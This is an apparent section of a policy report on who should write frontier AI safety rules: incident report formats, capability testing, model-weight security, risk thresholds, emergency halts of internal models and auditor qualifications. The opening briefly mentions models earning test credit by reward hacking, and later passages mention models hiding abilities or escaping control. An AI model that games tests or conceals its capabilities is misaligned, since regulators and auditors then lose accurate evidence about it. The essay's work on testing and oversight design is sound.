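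Automatic scoring can also mislead. METR's staff check for "reward hacks", in which a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the test, and people review suspicious cases. METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A regulator should therefore keep test questions secret, change them often and use measures that catch opposite errors, as China does with its limits on wrong answers and wrong refusals. Passing the test also shouldn't excuse a company from fixing a danger it knows about.

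### Six questions for choosing the author

Circular A-119 and Article 41 mainly ask whether a consensus standard is practical to use or has arrived on time. A government could choose a route much earlier by asking about the requirement itself:

1. How much harm could happen while everyone waits?
2. How fast does the subject change?
3. Can an outsider measure compliance?
4. Who has the necessary knowledge?
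5. Does the rule decide how much risk people must bear?
6. How important is it that other countries use the same rule?

Government has reason to act without waiting for a consensus body when delay would cause serious harm or when the rule involves a choice about how much risk people bear. It should write less detail if the subject changes fast, compliance is hard to measure, or only companies have the necessary knowledge. If companies need the same rule in many countries, government should start from an international text or agree on one with other governments.

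A government can't simply add up the answers, because a requirement may need a public decision even though nobody can yet write it in detail. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Requirement | Harm from delay | Change | Measurable? | Who knows most | Choice about risk | Need for the same rule abroad | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report formats | Medium | Slow | Yes | Regulators | Small | High | Government |
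| Dangerous-capability tests | High | Very fast | Partly | Companies and specialist testers | Medium | High | Government writes the duty to test; testers write the tests |
| Protection of model weights | High | Medium | Partly | Security agencies and companies | Medium | Medium | Government sets the level; others supply the methods |
| Acceptable-risk thresholds | High | Slow | Poorly | Nobody | Very large | High | Government, with expert advice |
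| Emergency halt of internal models | High | Slow | Yes | Companies | Large | Low | Government sets the duty; companies design the system |
| Auditor qualifications | Medium | Medium | Partly | Auditors and specialist testers | Small | High | Government on independence; a consensus body on skills |

### Incident report formats

Officials already know how to collect information, and a form for recording when an incident began, which model was involved and who was harmed doesn't need rewriting every time models improve. Schuett and colleagues also favour specific rules for incident reporting. They think regulators may not need standards bodies to write these rules, since companies have commercial reasons to disclose little and industry has more influence over standards bodies than over regulators.

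A common format would be useful because the EU, New York and California already set different reporting deadlines. If each also used its own form, officials in one place might not realise they were reading about the same event as officials in another.

A single international standard for incident reports would be better, and companies could object that every new government form adds to this confusion. But governments can agree on the main fields without waiting for a consensus body. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. The form should leave space for a free description, because the most important incident may be of a kind nobody thought to list.

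### Dangerous-capability tests

The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Schuett and colleagues point out that the best technique can differ between models and that the developer's staff usually know it best. They would keep even voluntary standards on elicitation fairly general.

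AI can't yet write useful new tests fast enough to keep up with improving models. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The government can still write the duties that accompany the tests. It could require developers to test a model before internal use as well as before release, to test a version without safeguards, and to record how much effort they put into eliciting the model's capabilities. These duties would remain useful after any particular test became obsolete.

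A broad duty to test would still let companies choose tests they expect to pass, and nobody could compare the results. To prevent this, a public institute could run a small set of secret tests on every frontier model and replace them when they stopped distinguishing between models. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, so a short testing period before release seems practical. The law would give the institute access to the models and let it change the tests without a new act of parliament.

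### Protection of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. A thief who copies them gets the model's abilities for a fraction of the training cost and can remove its safeguards. Governments can contribute more to protecting weights than to most AI subjects, because national security agencies understand attacks by foreign states better than many companies do. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have already described five levels of protection, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states.

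Companies want to prevent theft of their models, but they count mainly their own losses. Suppose a theft would cost the company €1 billion and everyone else €10 billion, and a €200 million security system would cut the chance of theft by five percentage points. On average, the system would save the company €50 million, too little to justify its price, but it would save society as a whole €550 million. The government should therefore decide what level of protection a model needs, based on what it could be used to do if stolen, and hire skilled attackers to test whether the company meets that level.

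Security specialists might object that a public rule tells attackers what to expect, and that if every company used the same defence, one flaw could expose them all. These are good reasons for the rule to specify the level of protection and not the design. Existing consensus standards can cover ordinary matters such as staff access and software updates, and security agencies can share sensitive details privately.

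### Acceptable-risk thresholds

Under the EU code and the American state laws, companies largely set their own limits on risk. Even a careful company may consider only the risk from its own models. If six developers each accepted an independent one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the public would face an almost 6% chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years (1 − 0.999^60). No single company can limit the total risk, and a committee of companies has no right to accept it for everyone else.

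The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar question and published safety goals in 1986. One goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. The regulator could then judge its technical rules against that goal.

The main argument against setting a numerical legal limit on AI risk is that nobody can measure the risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, but there is no equivalent method for estimating how likely a model is to escape human control. METR studied the narrower question of research speed and found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. A company with a legal limit of one in 10,000 would be tempted to produce an estimate just below it.

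The first limits should therefore cover things testers can observe. A government could prohibit the general release of a model that lets an untrained person break into a well-defended network, and publish its reasons. Schuett and colleagues would probably consider this premature, because methods for setting such thresholds are still new. But if the government waits, companies will make the same decision with similarly poor evidence and more to gain from a lax limit.

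### Emergency halt of internal models

An emergency halt stops every running copy of a model, including copies the company uses only internally. A consensus body would add little, since different companies' halt systems don't have to work together. The company must design the system because it knows where its models run. The law can specify who may order a halt, what justifies one and how quickly the company must comply.

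Inspectors could measure compliance by timing drills. They should hold some drills without warning, or companies could prepare for them as Volkswagen prepared for emissions tests. Deciding when to order a halt on ambiguous evidence is harder. Because stopping costs the company money and continuing may endanger other people, the company shouldn't be the only one with the power to decide.

A halt order could also do harm. A company may use the same model to watch its network for intruders, so stopping the model could leave the network undefended. A government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes, which is probably the best argument for leaving the decision to companies. The law could reduce both dangers by requiring a tested backup and by making an order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a court extends it.

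### Auditor qualifications

A technology auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the White House accord needs rules for the outside auditors that companies have promised to hire, partly to stop auditors who do poor work from undercutting those who do it properly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and could benefit from strict entry rules, but the concern is reasonable because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

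American accounting had the same problem. The profession wrote its own auditing standards until the collapse of Enron and other scandals. In 2002 Congress created a board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission, to write the standards for auditing public companies. For AI, the government should decide which financial ties disqualify an auditor and who receives the full report. These rules will matter more if the accord gains legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this when the companies signed the accord.

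A consensus body is better placed than government to define the skills auditors need. ISO and IEC published a standard in 2025 for organisations that audit AI management systems. It covers only part of the job, because checking whether a company followed its procedures takes very different skills from testing whether a model is hiding an ability.

Strict qualifications could backfire while so few people can do this work. A large audit firm can collect certificates more easily than a small research group that understands the models better. One solution would be a practical exam, in which candidates look for flaws that the examiners have planted in a model.

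### How to limit the damage from a bad rule

Officials will sometimes write a poor rule, or a good one that a consensus standard later makes unnecessary. Lawmakers can limit the damage, but they need to plan for it before the drafting starts. This is how it might work for a law on protecting model weights:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The law passes; a consensus body and government officials both start drafting |
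| October 2027 | Officials publish their draft for comment |
| January 2028 | If no adequate standard exists, officials finish the government text |
| July 2028 | The government text takes effect |
| January 2029, then yearly | Officials review and revise it |
| July 2031 | It expires unless officials renew it and explain why |

Setting a fixed date for government to step in avoids the argument under Article 41 about whether a late standard will still arrive within a "reasonable period". In this timetable, officials start drafting at once, and whether they finish depends on whether the committee has delivered a standard by January 2028. Lawmakers should base the date on how much harm delay could do, but a date the committee cannot meet gives it little reason to try.

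**Early parallel drafting.** A government that starts only after the committee fails adds its own drafting time to the delay. Starting early is worthwhile if

p × T × H > C,

where p is the chance that the committee fails, T is the number of years that an early draft would save, H is the harm from each year of delay, and C is the cost of drafting. Suppose ten officials cost €1.5 million for a year, the committee has an even chance of failing, and the draft would save one year. The work pays off if a year's delay does more than €3 million of harm, which is a low bar for a serious risk. A published draft can also improve the committee's text, as happened with button batteries under Reese's Law.

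An expiry date forces someone to reconsider rules that were meant to be temporary. The American accounting board adopted the profession's existing standards as "interim" standards in 2003, and some were still in force two decades later. But an expiry date can leave a gap if officials are busy or lawmakers can't agree, so the broad legal duty should continue when the detailed text expires.

Reviewing a rule every year makes it harder for officials to forget it, but AI tests can become outdated sooner than that. The law could also require an early review when a test can no longer measure the strongest models, as happened with METR's test in May 2026.

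An equivalence clause, like the one in Article 41, would let a company use another method if it proved that the method gave equivalent protection. Equivalence is easy to judge for an emergency halt, because both methods can be timed. It is much harder to judge for weight security, so the law should say who judges the evidence and set a deadline for an answer, perhaps 60 days. The clause shouldn't let a company replace the public limit on risk with its own.

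Once a consensus body produces a standard that protects people at least as well as the government's rule, officials can adopt it and withdraw their own text. They should accept results from the old tests for perhaps a year afterward. The government also needs to keep enough experts to judge later editions of the standard, because the body could weaken it.
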